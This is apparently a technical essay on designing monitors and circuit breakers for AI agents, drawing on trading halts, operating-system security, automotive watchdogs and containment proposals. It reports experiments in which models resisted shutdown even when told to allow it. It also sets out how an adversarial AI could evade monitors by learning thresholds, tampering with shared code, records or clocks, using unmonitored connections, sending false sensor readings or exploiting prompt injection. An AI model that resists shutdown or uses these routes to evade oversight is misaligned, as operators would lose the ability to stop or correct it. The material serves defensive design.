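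Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old program too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which the commission adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block clearly erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over them, even when a customer's algorithm chooses the trades, so the customer cannot raise its own limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

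The rule helps by giving the broker authority over the limits, but the broker still has to make sure its own software cannot bypass them. Knight was both the broker and the operator of the faulty router, and a company that runs its own AI agents is likewise responsible for both the agents and the limits on them.

### Breakers for populations of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes circuit breakers for economies in which AI agents trade services with one another. Monitors would look for volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or a burst of newly created tools. A tiered response might start by raising the cost of transactions or slowing down the fastest agents, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity.

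The proposal sets no numerical thresholds for these signs, and choosing them would be difficult. A stock market has an index that everyone accepts as a measure of trouble, but a sudden rise in transactions between agents could be either a runaway loop or a holiday sale.

Concentration is easier to measure. A common method is to square each group's share of activity and add the results. If one group makes 55 per cent of all transactions and nine others make 5 per cent each, the score is:

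0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

A breaker with a limit of 0.25 would trip. But if the dominant group spread its transactions evenly over 11 false identities, the monitor would count 20 groups with 5 per cent each, and the score would drop to 0.05. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity that can be traced to a verified legal owner.

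Designers could try out thresholds on simulated agents first. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested price limits and trading halts on simulated traders during a burst of erroneous orders. The two prevented price falls about equally well when they had the same settings. But according to the paper, real prices often fall for reasons other than erroneous orders, and a simulation of AI agents would have the same weakness if the real agents behaved differently.

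AI agents may well anticipate thresholds, as traders do. An agent with a deadline has the same reason as the pension fund to hurry before a pause. Agents that run on the same model might all hurry at the same moment. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents, whereas US exchanges publish their thresholds. Secrecy could help for a while, but agents could learn roughly where a threshold is by noting when pauses happen, and then tell each other.

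The trading record suggests making the first pause short and leaving a wide gap before the next threshold, so that agents gain little by rushing to act before a halt. This conflicts with the case for latching a breaker after a safety trip. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, full activity resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That could take hours, which would give agents a strong reason to act before the breaker trips. A reasonable compromise is a short timed pause for all agents, since most have done nothing wrong, and a latch for those that caused the trouble. If nobody has identified those agents by the end of the pause, the operator has to choose between extending it and risking a restart.

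A pause also has to stop the agents from planning together. A trading halt is partly meant to give traders time to think and to enter or cancel orders, but agents that kept running for 15 minutes could use that time to coordinate their next move.

Markets also show why one operator's monitor is not enough. Only Knight could tell that its customers' orders were already complete, but no single broker could measure a fall across the whole market. In the Hugging Face attack, the evidence was similarly split between the victim and the company running the agents. A shared breaker would need information from both sides and someone with the authority to act on it.

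The US breaker works because every stock exchange obeys the same halt message. AI agents act through websites, email, company servers and their own machines, so no single message can stop them all. Tomašev and colleagues deal with this by assuming a closed environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, whose monitors check everything that enters or leaves. They acknowledge that the agents' work is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to that world is a possible way out. An agent with a second, unmonitored connection could keep trading through a halt.

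Exchanges can also cancel some trades recorded after a halt begins. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 such trades across four halts. Operators of AI-driven systems cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

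## Where the monitor can sit outside the AI

An operator who cannot undo an action has to block it before it takes effect, which requires a monitor that the AI cannot switch off. Designers can run this monitor as a separate program on the AI's computer, or put it in a different building or somewhere in between.

### Six positions

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to use files, devices or the network. A *hypervisor* works one layer below the kernel and divides a physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

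| Position | What it can observe | What it can stop | Typical delay | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process on the same machine | The full content of requests that reach it | Any action that has to pass through it | Milliseconds, more under load | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Operating-system kernel | Programs' use of files, devices and the network | Single file or network operations | Microseconds or less | Anyone who can load or update kernel code |
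| Hypervisor | Memory, processor state, disk blocks, network packets | A virtual machine, or its access to a device | Microseconds to intercept, longer to interpret | Administrators of the physical machine |
| Separate processor | Signals on its own wires, and answers to its questions | Outputs whose power or signal lines it controls | Milliseconds to a fraction of a second | Anyone who can update its firmware or rewire it |
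| Separate network or site | Traffic on its link, and readings from remote sensors | Communication across that link | Milliseconds, or minutes if a person decides | Administrators of that network |
| Physical interlock | One or two physical quantities | Power or movement | Tens of milliseconds for a fast relay | Anyone who can reach it or change its settings |

The delays are approximate and depend on the equipment. Whether the AI can access the monitor matters more than how far away the monitor is. A separate process that the AI has no permission to access is safer than a server in another country if the AI has that server's administrator password.

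Many agents lack even a separate process for their checks. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

### Distance hides meaning

Garfinkel and Rosenblum described the basic trade-off in placing an intrusion detector in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). A detector that runs on the machine it protects has an excellent view of that machine, but an intruder can attack it there. Moving it to the network makes it harder to attack but gives it a poor view of what is happening inside the machine. As a compromise, they ran the detector outside a virtual machine and let it read the machine's memory through the hypervisor, an approach they called *virtual machine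 introspection*.

The hypervisor gives the detector only raw memory, processor registers and disk blocks. To list the running programs, the detector needs the location where this version of the operating system keeps its first process record. It reads that record, follows a pointer to the next one, and so on to the end of the chain. Researchers call the difference between raw bytes and useful facts the *semantic gap*. An intruder who controls the kernel can hide a running program from the detector by removing its record from the chain.

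*SoK*, by Jain, Baig and colleagues, reviewed twelve years of work on this problem and found that much of the progress depended on again trusting the operating system inside the virtual machine. An intruder could not reach such a detector but could still feed it false information.

Another difficulty with AI is that a program's actions may not reveal the reason for them. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with network security, where a filter that checks packets cannot recognise a database attack inside an ordinary web request. Similarly, a kernel cannot recognise a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. If a prompt injection on a web page causes an agent to overwrite a file it has permission to change, the kernel processes the change as a routine write. The paper proposes a layer that tracks where an agent's instructions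 and memories came from, with kernel checks as a backstop.

The battery dispatcher's order to charge at 2 megawatts shows how the information changes with position:

- A gate in a separate process receives the order itself and can compare it with the household load.
- The kernel handles a program sending a few dozen bytes to a battery's network address.
- The hypervisor handles a packet. If the program encrypted the order, a monitor there has to find the original text in memory.
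- A monitor on another network receives only the encrypted packet and its destination.
- The relay on the cable measures a rising current.

The relay has no information about the order, but it measures the load on the cable, which is what the utility wants to limit. A sensor far from the AI can't detect the purpose of an action, only its effect, and only once the effect has begun.

A monitor that cannot interpret a message can still enforce a coarser rule. In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person marks each sensitive file as "allow", "deny" or "no egress", and the Linux kernel enforces the choice. A program may read a "no egress" file, but the kernel then stops that program from sending anything over the network. The restriction spreads to other programs that receive data from the first one through files and several other channels.

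Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the intended result. On physical hardware, the checks added about half a microsecond each time a program opened, read and closed a file, which slowed three file-heavy workloads by 36 to 62 per cent. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model would probably slow down much less.

This rule would suit a coding agent that has to read a file of passwords, but it would be useless for the dispatcher, which reads the meters to decide what orders to send. The kernel cannot distinguish an order to a battery from a leaked record of when a family is away.

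### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel. The panel worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run programs, which is close to the position of an adversarial AI agent. Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements:

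1. Nobody it governs can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

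The same requirements show the weak point of each position:

| Position | Tamper-proof? | Always invoked? | Small enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | If the AI lacks administrator rights | If the AI has no other route to its tools | The monitor may be, but the operating system under it isn't |
| Operating-system kernel | If the AI cannot load kernel code or exploit a flaw | For the operations it covers | No, Linux has tens of millions of lines of code |
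| Hypervisor | If the AI cannot escape the virtual machine or administer the host | For devices and the network, but not for most activity inside the virtual machine | Sometimes, and researchers have mathematically verified small ones |
| Separate processor | If the AI cannot update its firmware | If it controls every output that matters | Often |
| Separate network or site | If the AI has no account there | If the AI has no other connection | Rarely |
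| Physical interlock | If the AI cannot change its settings | For the quantity it measures | Usually |

Anderson's requirements assume that the system has correctly identified every user, that the hardware works and that the equipment is physically secure. An AI that steals an administrator's password can therefore get past a perfect reference monitor, which will treat it as the administrator.

### A chip that questions the engine computer

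In a modern car, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer that controls the engine. A fault in the computer could make the car accelerate by itself. Carmakers developed a shared design to prevent this, called E-Gas. *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) describes it as a recommendation that came out of manufacturers' efforts to harmonise their safety measures. The design has three levels:

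1. The engine-control program works out how much torque (turning force) the engine should produce, then sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
2. A monitoring program on the same processor separately calculates the highest torque that the pedal position justifies. It compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing.
3. A separate chip acts as a question-and-answer watchdog, testing whether the processor is working properly.

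Suppose the pedal position justifies at most 80 newton-metres and the engine is producing 150. The monitoring program detects the excess and cuts the engine's output. If a processor fault has also disabled the monitoring program, the answers to the chip's questions should be wrong or late. The chip counts these errors and, when there are too many, switches off the circuits that drive the throttle and fuel injectors. It has its own line to these circuits, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the faulty processor.

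*E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a blog summary of the design, gives some of its supporting rules. Monitoring of the main controller must be simple and robust, and a dedicated chip may do it. The car must test its redundant shutoff paths in every driving cycle, because a switch that is stuck closed would otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. The shutoff paths must also keep working if a faulty power supply drifts from its normal voltage.

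E-Gas handles the semantic gap by dividing the monitoring work. The torque comparison needs detailed information about the engine, so it runs close to the controller. The separate chip only has to check whether answers are correct.

If an AI replaced the engine-control program in this design, the questions would still detect a broken processor, because random faults rarely produce a series of right answers on time. But an AI that could rewrite the monitoring program might remove the torque limit and still answer correctly. The design therefore works against an adversarial AI only if the AI cannot change the other software on its processor.

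### One watchdog or three

Designers of ordinary watchdogs face a similar choice. *Flexible Development of Dependability Services* (De Florio, Donatelli and Dondossola, 2002) examines software watchdogs for computers that control electrical substations. A watchdog on the same computer as the program it monitors detects a missing heartbeat sooner and uses fewer resources. A watchdog on another computer is less likely to fail with the program, but a slow network can delay a heartbeat and cause a false alarm.

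Substations traditionally also have a dedicated hardware watchdog. If the control system cannot recover from an error and nothing resets this watchdog in time, it disconnects the control system from the plant and leaves the plant in an acceptable state.

De Florio and colleagues combined three software watchdogs, which can raise the alarm when any one, at least two, or all three time out. Suppose each watchdog has a 1 per cent chance of missing a hang and a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm in a given period:

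| Watchdogs needed for an alarm | Chance of missing a hang | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001 per cent | 2.97 per cent |
| At least two | 0.03 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| All three | 2.97 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |

These figures hold only if the watchdogs fail independently, so the three should run on different computers. If all three must agree to raise the alarm, a single crashed watchdog disables it. Voting doesn't help against an AI that sends its heartbeats on time while issuing harmful orders.

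### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, present a gate for AI agents that their company, ARYA Labs, released in June 2026. Despite its name, it is a separate process and not part of an operating system's kernel. They argue that a gate like this needs four properties:

- *Process separation*: the gate runs in its own process, and the AI cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
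- *A single path*: every consequential action has to pass the gate before it takes effect, because the AI has no other route.
- *Failing closed*: the system refuses an action if the gate is unreachable or its reply is invalid. The agent cannot start without the gate and must stop acting if it loses contact for too long.
- *Outside evidence*: every approved action goes into a log that outsiders can check. The operator signs the log's chain of entries with a key that the gate doesn't have.

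The first two properties closely match Anderson's first two requirements. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that competing products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, lack the single path because the agent's own software has to call the check, which leaves any route without that call unguarded.

Suppose an agent asks to edit a file. The request goes through these steps:

1. A web server in front of the application intercepts the request. This also catches requests that try to bypass the application.
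2. A check inside the application, the main enforcement point, examines the request.
3. Another check runs at the tool that would edit the file.
4. A circuit breaker in the connecting software refuses the request if the safety kernel has stopped responding.
5. Otherwise, the safety kernel compares the request with its policy and returns a signed decision, which soon expires and cannot be reused.
6. The edit goes ahead only if every check permits it, and the log records it.

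The circuit breaker has the closed, open and half-open states described earlier. It can safely reset itself because it trips when the safety kernel fails, not when the agent misbehaves, and its probe only requests a decision from the safety kernel.

Whether the breaker lets a request through depends on its state, whether the waiting time has passed, and whether a probe is already under way. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The verification tool Kani checked the actual program code for all 12. The breaker always refuses the request in the four combinations where it should: two in which it is open and the waiting time has not passed, and two in which it is half-open with a probe under way.

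This proof is sound, but it covers only twelve cases, which a person could check by hand. It assumes that the breaker has correct information about the time and the probe. Another tool, Z3, proved a broader property of a simplified model of the gate. The developers tested the parts that evaluate policy and sign decisions, but did not prove them correct. They still need to check that an agent cannot overload the system and so make the breaker rely on an outdated record that the safety kernel is reachable.

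ARYA Labs ran its main experiment on a replica of its self-improving AI system. An adversarial program tried to make 1,000 changes to the replica, 704 of which targeted protected parts such as the policy and the safety kernel. The safety kernel blocked all 704 and allowed the other 296. With the operator's kill switch on, it blocked 300 more changes, including 91 harmless ones.

These results are encouraging, but the developers tested their own product against an adversary they had designed. Hundreds of variations on known attacks reveal little about an attack that nobody has thought of. As Anderson wrote, if expert teams try to break into a system and fail, its security is still unknown. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their result does not prove completeness, and they had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation.

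They also left untested the important assumption that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the helper process that manages the policy. An agent with administrator rights on that machine might be able to do both.

With 20 requests at once, 99 per cent finished within 497 milliseconds, compared with 920 for an earlier version in another programming language. The developers say the system met a 10-millisecond limit on its production machine, but they don't give the load. A half-second delay would be acceptable for a dispatcher that sends orders every few seconds, but too long for emergency braking, because a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time.

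### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for containing a more dangerous AI, one that studies its confinement to find a way out. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the virtual machines it controls, and traces left in the shared hardware can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine would run the AI model and the hypervisor on different cores with separate memory, and the model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

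The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, read its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. To use a network, disk or graphics processor, the model would have to leave a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would examine the request and carry it out if it was reasonable.

This arrangement protects the monitor while giving it access to the model's full internal state. Guillotine relies on a separate "misbehavior detector" to interpret that state, but doesn't specify its design.

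Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally. The second restricts its communication, the third cuts off all communication, and the fourth shuts down the machine and disconnects its cables. The fifth destroys the cables, and the sixth destroys the whole installation, for example by fire or flooding. The hypervisor's software can only move the model to a stricter level. Any three of the seven human administrators can tighten the restrictions, but loosening them takes five. An AI that won over four administrators therefore could not loosen its restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them.

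The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange heartbeats, and the machine goes offline if the heartbeats stop. This is reasonable for a research model but dangerous for a dispatcher maintaining the power supply after a storm.

Guillotine is a proposal, and the paper reports no prototype or measurements. Large models do most of their computation on graphics processors, so sending every request to those processors through the hypervisor could be slow.

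### Placing the sensor, rule and actuator separately

The utility in the battery example doesn't have to put its whole monitor in one position. It could divide the parts like this:

| Part | Position | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | On the cable, wired directly to a locked cabinet | The dispatcher cannot change the reading |
| Decision rule | Small computer in the cabinet | The dispatcher has no account on it |
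| Actuator | Control electronics in each battery | They accept only orders that the cabinet has signed |

If an order would take the cable over its 5-megawatt limit, the cabinet does not sign it. The dispatcher can still send the unsigned order straight to the battery, but the battery will reject it.

The cabinet also has to count approved orders that have not yet changed the sensor reading. Otherwise, it could approve two orders that together overload the cable.

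The cabinet can fail, so each signed order should expire after, say, ten seconds. A battery without a valid order then stays idle if the main grid is connected, and otherwise adjusts its output to keep the local grid's frequency steady. The battery does this on its own, so the fallback works even if the storm has cut the link to the cabinet. The utility must keep the dispatcher from updating the batteries' firmware, because the dispatcher could otherwise remove both the signature check and the fallback.

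Forecasting when the batteries will run out takes a larger monitor, which would probably run on the utility's server, closer to the dispatcher. The utility could let this monitor send the cabinet stricter limits but never looser ones, as in Guillotine. If the dispatcher corrupted the forecasting monitor, the 5-megawatt limit would still hold. But the corrupted monitor could set the charging limit to zero and leave the batteries empty before the evening peak, so the cabinet should also have a minimum for that limit, which only a person can lower.

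## Why a monitor inside the component it supervises can fail with it

The utility could also put its forecasting monitor inside the dispatcher's own program. The monitor would then have every forecast and draft order as soon as the dispatcher produced it. The argument against this has four steps:

1. A monitor's verdict depends on its code, its inputs, its records, its clock and its running state (whether and when it gets to run).
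2. If the dispatcher can change any of these, it can change the verdict.
3. Whatever corrupts the dispatcher, such as a software bug or an attacker, may therefore corrupt the verdict too.
4. An "all clear" is then least reliable when the dispatcher is most likely to be dangerous.

Suppose the dispatcher goes wrong on one day in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these failures. If the monitor's own failures are unrelated, a bad day goes unnoticed about once in 20,000 days. But if whatever corrupts the dispatcher also disables the monitor half the time, a bad day goes unnoticed about once in 1,900 days:

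0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.000525

Tests on a healthy dispatcher would not reveal the difference, because the monitor works well then.

### Five channels

The dispatcher and the monitor may share *code*. Suppose both use the same function to convert kilowatts to megawatts, and an update to the dispatcher makes that function divide by 10,000 instead of 1,000. A load of 6 megawatts then appears as 0.6 megawatts in both programs, so the monitor raises no alarm.

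The monitor's inputs may pass through the dispatcher. If a household meter fails, the dispatcher might fill the gap with its own forecast, and the monitor would then check the dispatcher's order against that forecast instead of a meter reading.

Some rules depend on stored records. For example, a monitor that latches after three blocked orders in an hour has to keep a count. If the dispatcher deletes old files to free disk space, it may delete the count too, and the monitor starts again from zero.

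Deadlines and rate limits depend on a clock. If a watchdog timer shares an oscillator with the program it monitors and that oscillator slows to half speed, the program kicks the timer half as often, but the timer also counts half as fast, so it never fires. Koopman (2010), in *effective use of external watchdog*, therefore recommends an external watchdog with its own oscillator. Some chips partly solve the problem with an on-chip watchdog that has an independent clock source (Texas Instruments, 2025). For another family of chips, Texas Instruments (2024) "highly recommends" adding an external watchdog with its own clock, reset and power.

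A monitor also has to keep running. If the dispatcher starts a huge forecast that occupies the processor, a check due every second may run only once a minute. A fault can also make the program skip a check. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) points out this weakness in comparison checks.

Closing one channel does not close the others. A monitor with a perfect clock can still receive a false meter reading.

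### Random faults, manipulated inputs and conflicting goals

The seriousness of the flaw depends on what has gone wrong. A random fault is the mildest case, because nothing directs it at the monitor. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports 100,000 simulated runs of an experimental processor chip, each with one random bit-flip. Only 904 runs had a functional error: 822 timed out, 42 raised a processor exception, and 40 finished with a wrong result. A watchdog could handle the timeouts and exceptions, which make up about 96 per cent of the errors. This figure is only a rough guide, because the chip's designers assumed a working watchdog without testing one, and the chip has more protection than most.

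A random bit flip is also unlikely to hit a watchdog. If a watchdog used 25 of the chip's 20,921 one-bit registers, only about one flip in 840 would hit it.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lets designers claim credit for watchdogs that catch faults of this kind. According to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, they can claim low coverage for a simple watchdog with its own time base, medium coverage if it also has a time window, and high coverage if the order of the program's steps is also checked. In the standard, these grades correspond to detecting 60, 90 and 99 per cent of dangerous failures. But Analog Devices warns against relying solely on a watchdog inside the processor, since a defect in the chip may disable both the processor and the watchdog.

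Wrong results are harder to catch than hangs. Some runs in the fault simulations in *CHAOS* (2026) gave incorrect output without crashing or timing out. *CHAOS* identified these by comparing each run with a fault-free one, which the operator of a live system usually doesn't have.

Someone who manipulates an AI's inputs can do more damage, because the same text may mislead both the AI and its monitor. Suppose the dispatcher reads a web page that falsely says the cable's limit has risen to 7 megawatts. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the dispatcher's prompt to check each order against the limit, that one false sentence can corrupt both the order and the check. If a separate program holds the limit, the attacker also has to find a way to change the limit there. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that inputs that influence an agent can also reach any control in the agent's own memory space.

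The flaw is most serious when the AI can achieve its objective better by continuing than by stopping, because even an AI with no survival instinct then has a reason to disable the monitor. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing a task, and the monitor has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it first. Disabling the monitor is then worth 3 points on average. If engineers detect tampering half the time and deduct 5 points when they do, the average penalty is 2.5 points, so the AI still gains 0.5 points by tampering.

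Trained models do not necessarily weigh their options this way, but models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, including some by Palisade Research that Dobrin and Chmiel cite. In a number of trials, they did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

An AI with such an objective could look for the weakest of the five channels and wait for a good moment to use it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, discuss this problem for *tripwires*, monitors that shut an AI down when they detect signs of danger. Tripwires would be useless against an AI with full control over its hardware, because it might bypass or remove them. They recommend keeping the tripwires out of any memory the AI can read, so that it cannot study them for weaknesses.

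Moving the monitor outside the AI reduces this danger but does not remove it. Babcock and colleagues found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years.

### Missing protections in three coding agents

Many current agents leave several of these channels open. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems, which have protected their monitors from ordinary programs for decades. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. The title refers to how an agent normally acts with all the authority of the person who started it.

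The study took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in AI agents:

| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works much as in an operating system | 11 |
| Exists, but depends on the model's cooperation or on a check with a way around it | 26 |
| Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

The watchdog is among the missing mechanisms. Li and colleagues found nothing inside the agents that would detect a hang.

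They then tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested the actions directly, which showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of what a model chose to do. In others, a real model chose the actions. The results matched the original analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2.

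Four findings bear directly on inside monitors:

- Rules written in the prompt meet none of the three requirements for a reference monitor. The model may ignore them, other text in the prompt can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance.
- Agents could write to their own records. When a session resumed, all three agents loaded an altered record without checking where it came from.
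- A reported stop could leave a process running. One agent's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process continued.
- Permission monitors based on AI models failed closed but received text that the agent controlled.

Li and colleagues gave two such monitors five kinds of failed reply from the underlying model, including empty replies and dropped connections. The monitors blocked the action in all ten cases, though only after one to three minutes of retrying. Both monitors read the text of the proposed action, and one also read the agent's justification and stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. The agent could therefore influence what the monitors read, but the researchers did not try to persuade either monitor to approve something harmful, so the experiment does not show how easily an agent could exploit that influence.

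The agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An agent told not to install software before Monday could therefore install it early if a tool gave it the wrong day. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock instead.

In some experiments, the model's behavior made up for a missing protection. Most of the agents' editing tools would overwrite a change that someone else had just made to a file. When a real model controlled the agent, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs, usually because the model reread the file before editing it. Rereading helps prevent accidental overwrites, but an adversarial agent could skip it.

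The study's experiments used only one model, without the agents' interactive interfaces, on particular product versions that may since have changed. The verdicts on 84 of the mechanisms rest on analysis alone. Most of the real-model tests were run only five times, and even identical results in all five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The study reports no success rates for attacks.

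The count of 65 missing mechanisms covers only protections inside the agent, and an operator who runs the agent in a well-designed sandbox may get some of the same protection from outside. The mechanisms also differ greatly in importance, so the count is a weaker reason for concern than the open records and the unreliable stop.

### Can a compromised system diagnose itself?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, gives a more general argument against putting a monitor inside the system it supervises. A system that uses its ordinary reasoning to check whether it is compromised relies on the same capacity that may be compromised. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third to check it, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that something must interrupt the system without going through its reasoning, and compares this to a hardware watchdog. The paper is philosophical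 and includes no experiments.

The argument is strongest when the only evidence is the system's own report. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dispatcher is corrupted, and an engineer asks it whether it is working properly. A healthy dispatcher always answers yes. If the corruption is a random fault that garbles the answer half the time, a yes lowers the chance of corruption to about 1 in 2,000. But if a corrupted dispatcher also always answers yes, the answer leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000.

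Redundancy weakens the argument, because a component doesn't have to diagnose itself if something can compare it with another. The Trikarenos chip runs the same program on three processor cores and takes a majority vote. In simulation, 34,524 bit-flips hit the cores, and none caused a functional error. The vote corrected many of the faults, and most of the others had no effect on the result.

*Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers injected disturbances into several versions of a processor. The ordinary version reported no errors because it had nothing to compare its results with. When the researchers duplicated selected parts and compared the outputs, the normalized rate of visible errors rose to 0.82. With three copies and a vote, the rate was 0.18, because the vote corrected many errors without reporting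 them. A system that reports no errors may therefore be healthy or unable to detect them.

The comparator can also fail. On the Trikarenos chip, the voting logic was unprotected, and faults in it seem to account for 21 of the 904 functional errors. A comparator may be simple enough for engineers to verify completely, in which case it becomes a root of trust and doesn't need its own monitor. Extra layers, like the three substation watchdogs, also help if they fail independently, though they never give certainty.

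Copies of the same AI share its flaws. Voting among three copies of the dispatcher would catch a bit-flip in one of them, but it would miss a bad order caused by a flaw in their training, because all three would issue it.

Simple self-tests also help against partial damage. Sarma gives the example of an autopilot that receives contradictory instrument readings and carries on, unable to detect that its own processing is compromised. Real autopilots can at least detect the contradiction. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The pilots then lost control and the aircraft crashed.

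A hardware watchdog can also fail with the program it monitors, because it relies on that program's kicks, the periodic signals that reset its timer. A fault in the program can't corrupt an outside watchdog's decision to interrupt, but it can corrupt the signals on which that decision is based.

### What inside monitors do well

A monitor inside the AI system can directly read the AI's reasoning and activations, as well as the options the AI considered and rejected. For the battery dispatcher, the monitor could compare the forecast behind an order with the last few days' demand before the order goes out.

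A watchdog inside the processor responds faster than an external one. Koopman gives the example of a designer who wants a watchdog to act after 300 milliseconds but whose external chip has a minimum timeout of one second. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 6 metres in 300 milliseconds and 20 metres in a second. Koopman recommends using both watchdogs and kicking them at the same time, so that the internal one handles most hangs quickly and the external one catches the rare failures that disable the internal one.

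Most everyday mistakes probably leave a monitor inside the component working. A dispatcher that misreads a date or confuses two batteries has no reason to interfere with the check that would catch the error. Removing the monitor because it fails against an adversary would let many of these errors through.

An alarm from a monitor inside the component it supervises is usually better evidence than the absence of one, because an adversarial AI has much more to gain from suppressing an alarm than from raising a false one. Designers can therefore let the inside monitor block an action but never let it approve one that an outside monitor has refused.

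### Sensing inside, deciding outside

One compromise leaves only the sensor inside the AI and moves the decision elsewhere. The question-and-answer watchdog already works this way. In the version Analog Devices describes, an external chip holds an eight-bit number. The processor reads it, shifts the bits one place, computes a new last bit and sends back the result within a set time. The chip uses the response to determine whether to reset the processor.

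For an AI, the inside sensor could be a probe on the model's activations. It would send a score every second to a separate computer, which would hold the threshold, the history of scores and the switch that cuts the AI's access to its tools. This protects most of the five channels:

| Channel | Whole monitor inside | Sensor inside, decision outside |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AI may change all of it | AI may change only the sensor |
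| Inputs | Exposed | Still exposed |
| Records | Exposed | Protected |
| Clock | Exposed | Protected |
| Running state | AI may stop the monitor | AI may stop the sensor, but the outside computer can treat silence as a trip |

The table assumes that the AI has no access to the outside computer. The main remaining danger is a sensor that keeps sending believable but false readings.

In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 450,000 faults in many designs of hardware malware detectors to study how damage affects them. These inside sensors are small classifiers built into a chip, and they use counts of processor events, such as memory accesses, to judge whether a program is malicious.

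In detectors based on decision trees, 72.3 per cent of the faults changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. An operator could hardly distinguish such a detector from an undamaged one by its output. Confirming a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 examples whose correct answers are known.

By definition, each of these silent faults does little harm to overall detection, but the damage is dangerous because it remains undiscovered and may combine with later faults. Other faults were much more harmful, including one that cut the share of malware detected by a tree-based detector from 97.0 to 36.9 per cent. A simpler detector, based on a weighted sum, had far fewer places where a fault could occur, but one flipped bit could make it miss all malware.

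Large losses are much easier to find if somebody tests for them. The formula behind the figure of 70,000 implies that about 90 known malware samples would usually be enough to detect a drop from 97 to 92 per cent. The outside computer could send such samples at intervals and check the detector's answers.

Redundancy helped here too. In 26 of 27 comparisons, combining ten detectors, each trained on a different random sample of the data and given an equal vote, reduced the share of faults that lowered detection by at least five points. Protecting only the most important parts of a detector also looked promising. For the tree-based detector that fell to 36.9 per cent, protecting 16 of its 115 parts would cut the worst loss from 60.1 points to 3.3. These results come from simulations that assume the protection works perfectly, and nobody has yet confirmed them on physical chips.

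An adversarial AI that controls its own sensor is a harder problem, because it might answer every test sample correctly and still send false readings about its own activity. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works but not that smoke can reach the sensor.

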